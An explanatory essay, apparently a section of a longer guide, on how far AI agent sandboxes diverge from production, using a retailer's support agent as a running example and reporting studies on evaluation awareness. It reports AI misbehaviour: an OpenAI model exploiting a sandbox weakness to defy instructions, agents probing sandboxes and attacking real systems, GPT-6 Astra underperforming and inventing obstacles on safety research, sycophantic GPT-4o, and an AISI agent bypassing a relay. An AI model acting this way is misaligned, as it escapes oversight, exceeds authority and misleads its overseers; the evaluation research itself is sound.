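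Anthropic advises benchmark developers to set resource limits generous enough to prevent accidental crashes but not so generous that they raise scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 later used this method to set its time, processor and memory limits. A company predicting its own production results should instead copy its live system's limits, even if they are tight, because its customers will experience the resulting crashes.

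The support agent uses little memory, so slow replies are a bigger risk. Anthropic's engineers noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they didn't measure this. The retailer can imitate a busy period by adding the delays it saw last December to the tools' replies.

### Elapsed time

Some faults appear only after a system has run for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's usual evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access to it.

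In one case, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The project's public instructions told contributors to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the public instructions, spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and submitted its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead of looking for a weakness, so a short test would have been adequate for them. A test that ended after half an hour would have missed the new model's behaviour.

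OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. The retailer can test for this quickly by moving the sandbox's clock forward. A run could begin with the missing lamp, jump forward two days, change the parcel's status, and continue with the customer's next message. The test should also include a forty-message conversation, since the refund policy may have dropped out of the context by then.

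A sandbox can exaggerate a problem when it gives agents more resources than they would have in production. In the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers can buy, and agents with more room were more likely to probe their sandbox.

### Other agents

A clean sandbox for each run keeps agents from influencing one another, but production offers no such protection. For example, other participants in a public contest saw the model's submission on GitHub before OpenAI withdrew it, and several record-setting entries built on its method. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same task. Claude found the submission, used its ideas and credited it, so Claude's score reflected what OpenAI's model had discovered.

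Nobody seems to have measured how much the presence of other agents changes an ordinary agent's failure rate. Some evidence suggests that this effect can change between versions of a model. OpenAI found that over one of the training runs behind the model that drove the Hugging Face break-in, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that an agent shouldn't have shared, became much more common. An old and a new version of the same model could therefore respond very differently to a note left by another agent.

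For the support agent, the retailer could add a few notes from other agents, some of them wrong, to the copied orders and have a language model play a customer's assistant in some of the conversations.

### The harness and the safeguards

A test that leaves out production safeguards may greatly overstate how dangerous a model is. After the break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside the scope of its task. The company's research tests normally use a light, generic system prompt. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI replaced it with the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding product, and found that such attempts could fall to less than 1% of the baseline.

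This is a very large effect, but OpenAI didn't publish the baseline rate. If it was 50%, 1% of that is still one run in 200. The harness and the prompt also changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The production set-up may have restrained the model, or made the task look like ordinary work in which real systems are at stake, or both.

Leaving out the safeguards was reasonable for OpenAI, which wanted to find out what the model could do at its worst, but it is a mistake for a company that wants to predict what customers will see. The retailer should test the support agent with the prompt, harness, filters and approval steps it will have in production. The retailer can also test the agent without the filters to learn how much it depends on them.

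The harness also affects how well a model performs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. A company can't tell from either score how the model will do with a harness the company built itself.

### The same task under another description

A test can contain the same work as production but describe it differently. OpenAI's researchers measured the effect of such differences in November 2026, after colleagues complained that Astra added unnecessary steps and reported nonexistent obstacles when they used it for safety research. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, each coding task came in two versions with technically identical code. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documents differed,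 so that one version looked like research on making AI safe and the other like research on making it more capable.

According to the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, which quotes the study at length, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety description and about 16% under the other description. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference. When the researchers added an instruction to be careful, Astra's gap grew by half.

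They then looked for the cause by removing runs from the comparison:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Those in which Astra openly refused | 5 points |
| Also those in which its reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those in which its reasoning showed even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last step suggests that ethical doubt is connected with the poor work, but it doesn't prove that doubt caused it, because the runs with doubts may also have had the more questionable or difficult tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically underperforming, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

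A team that tested both models only on the capability version would have predicted Sol's results on safety research correctly and overestimated Astra's by 6 points. The wording of a support test could matter in the same way, although nobody has shown that it does. If the sandbox calls its tool "refund_test" and production calls it "refund", the retailer has changed the description of the task. It can avoid this without extra work by using the production names everywhere.

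### What a model can tell about its situation

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Unlike the other items on the list, it can affect every request, even those the sandbox copies perfectly.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would hurt anybody. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A model that guesses would score 0.5, and one that always tells them apart would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three families of closed models.

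These figures show what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues regard them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

In the same study, which model wrote the replies in a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. Transcripts by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that read them, and replacing up to nine of the latest messages with new ones didn't remove this difference. If the retailer's new model continues conversations that the old one began, the old model's style may affect how test-like they seem to the new one.

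Reading a model's reasoning catches only some of this awareness, because a model can recognise a test without putting it into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards doesn't help much either, because the answer doesn't reveal what the model recognised while it was working. Researchers have therefore trained a model to write Python code in one style during tests and another otherwise, so that the style shows what the model has recognised even if its reasoning never mentions a test.

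Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves. The model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks a simulated action can't hurt anyone. Claude Mythos 5 continued an attack on real systems while describing them as a simulation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments in which researchers altered models' internal sense of being in a test. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied from model to model, so testers can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to every score.

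OpenAI says that its models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and that reasoning about being tested grew during training meant to improve the models' abilities. The trend seems to be continuing, as the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra showed.

An apparent improvement is harder to interpret when the model can recognise a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports that a form of training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% in its tests. If the training also made the model behave better specifically when it recognises a test, the reduction in production would be smaller.

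Two safety tests ranked the same pair of models in opposite orders, which shows how unreliable such comparisons can be. In OpenAI's evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI tested both models in simulated hacking exercises before Astra's release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. The difference in tasks may explain the whole disagreement. AISI also warned that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the models, and that it had tested them without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

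### What an agent found inside AISI's sandbox

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment that shows how hard it is for testers to remove the clues. AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox whose only outside access was to language models through internal relays, and told it to find out as much as it could about where it was and why.

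The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and security certificates. It used a username in the container's settings to find an employee's full name, and hardware identifiers to identify the cloud provider. A single request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had trained for its experiments, and the agent used these names to work out a correct timeline of the institute's research.

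AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, and each time the agent found another way to learn the same facts. When AISI added a relay to hide its internal addresses, the agent bypassed it by connecting directly to outside services, and read AISI's name in their certificates. It also worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

AISI had told the agent to look for clues, so the experiment shows which clues were available, not how many an agent would notice during ordinary work. The institute also warns that removing every detail may not help, because an agent can infer from an empty environment that it is in a test. Real computers contain old files, other people's work and half-finished jobs.

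The support agent can't run commands, so it sees only its prompt, the messages and the tools' replies. These can still reveal that it is being tested. For example, the orders database might have only 50 customers, or the company might have no record of complaints before today. Email addresses ending in example.com, which the retailer might use to keep test messages away from real customers, are another clue. The retailer can remove this clue and still protect customers by showing the model ordinary-looking addresses and having the email tool replace them with reserved ones before it sends anything. A masked copy of the full database is also better than a small invented one because it keeps the clutter of real records.

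### Changes that passed their tests and failed live

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the usual evaluations had looked good and a small group of real users had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the favourable results.

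None of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, so a more realistic sandbox would not have caught the fault. A test on live traffic also missed it, because people who enjoy flattery give it good ratings. The update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial alone. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have strengthened the same preference for agreement that skewed the live test's results.

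Three faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025 were in the serving software and hardware. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- **Routing.** Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Only the live system had that mixture of servers and traffic, so tests elsewhere couldn't reproduce the fault.
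- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on servers with one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' cloud services weren't affected. A test on different hardware would have missed it.
- **A compiler bug.** The software that prepares the model for those chips sometimes discarded the most likely next token. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes, and it could come and go depending on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. An earlier workaround had been hiding it until Anthropic removed the workaround.

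Anthropic had run benchmarks and released changes to small groups first, but its evaluations missed the problem. It says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the final answer can be right even when an earlier step went wrong. The routing fault was also hard to notice because it affected only a small share of requests at first. Anthropic's remedy was to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

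Anthropic's tests of its coding agent in spring 2026 missed how much users would mind less reasoning, a bug that appeared after a session had been idle for an hour, and the effect of a length limit on a wider range of tasks. Anthropic says an unrelated display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, and many employees weren't using the public build. The changes behind these problems affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like general inconsistency, and Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems at first.

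### Measuring the gap with the current version

The retailer can measure g(old) directly, because the old version is already live. It needs to run that version in the sandbox and compare its failure rate there with its failure rate in production.

Detecting a small difference between the sandbox and production takes many conversations when the samples are separate. If the rates are 4% and 5%, and the retailer checks 2,000 conversations in each place, the standard error of the difference is about 0.66 percentage points, so a one-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 conversations in each place, the standard error falls to about 0.29 points.

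Repeating the same live requests in the sandbox is much more efficient. Suppose the retailer takes 2,000 live conversations, restores each order to its state when the message arrived, and runs the old version again:

| | Succeeds in the sandbox | Fails in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded live | 1,890 | 10 |
| Failed live | 30 | 70 |

The live rate is 100 in 2,000, or 5%, and the sandbox rate is 80 in 2,000, or 4%. Only the 40 conversations whose results differ between live and sandbox affect the gap, and its standard error is √(40 − 20²/2,000)/2,000, or about 0.32 points. This estimate is nearly as precise as one from 10,000 separate conversations in each place.

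The 30 conversations that failed only in production are also worth reading one by one. If the courier's service timed out in 20 of them, the retailer can add those timeouts to its simulation. A few will have failed by chance, so the retailer should run each of the 30 several times in the sandbox before looking for a cause.

The same grader has to score both the sandbox and production results. If the retailer counts live failures from complaints and sandbox failures from the refund table, part of the gap between them will come from the different measures.

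This measurement can't reveal g(new), the new version's gap. The old version never made the extra queries that trigger the courier's limit, so its paired runs don't show the limit's effect. The old model may also be unaffected by a clue or description that changes the new one's behaviour, as Sol was in OpenAI's framing study. Adding the old gap to the new version's sandbox result would assume that the two gaps are equal.

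Past releases can show whether that assumption is reasonable. If the retailer has measured the gap for each of its last ten versions and it has always been between 0.8 and 1.2 points, the gap for a similar change will probably fall in the same range. But if those ten versions changed only the prompt, they are weak evidence about the gap after the first change of model. A shadow test can measure the part of that new gap that comes from live requests and services, but only a canary release can include customers' reactions to the new version.

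### How much fidelity is enough

A sandbox is good enough for a decision if the gap is unlikely to reverse it. The retailer can sometimes show this without measuring the new gap. Suppose the sandbox is accurate for every request it covers, and the new version is one point better there. In the worst case, the old version succeeds on every uncovered request and the new one fails them all. The new version is still better overall if the uncovered share *u* satisfies u < (1 − u) × 0.01, so the limit is just under 1% of requests. If the retailer has reason to think the two versions differ by at most 20 points on uncovered requests, the limit rises to almost 5%.

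The same calculation shows when extra realism is worth adding. A sandbox that covers 97% of requests is enough to choose between two versions that differ by four points, even in the worst case, but not between two that differ by one point.

To settle the question more generally, companies would have to publish the failure rates of many successive versions, both in the sandbox and in production. The change in the gap between the two rates from one version to the next is the important number. If those changes are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a one-point improvement in the sandbox will coincide with a worse result in production about 2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that rises to about 25%. OpenAI's replay forecasts for three releases are a start, but they cover only one company's chat models.

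Testers could then add one kind of realism at a time, such as production hardware, longer runs or delayed replies, and see whether the gap changes less. A kind that makes no difference isn't worth building. Which kinds matter would probably vary by system, since memory limits matter a great deal for a coding agent but hardly at all for one that processes refunds.

Evaluation awareness is harder to settle this way. The retailer can run the same requests with and without a particular clue, such as the example.com addresses, and see whether the failure rate changes. If it doesn't, that clue probably doesn't affect that model. But the model may suspect a test in both conditions for some other reason, and a company that rents its model can't look inside it to check. To settle the question, the retailer would have to compare the sandbox with live conversations that the model has no reason to doubt,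 and repeat the comparison for each new model.
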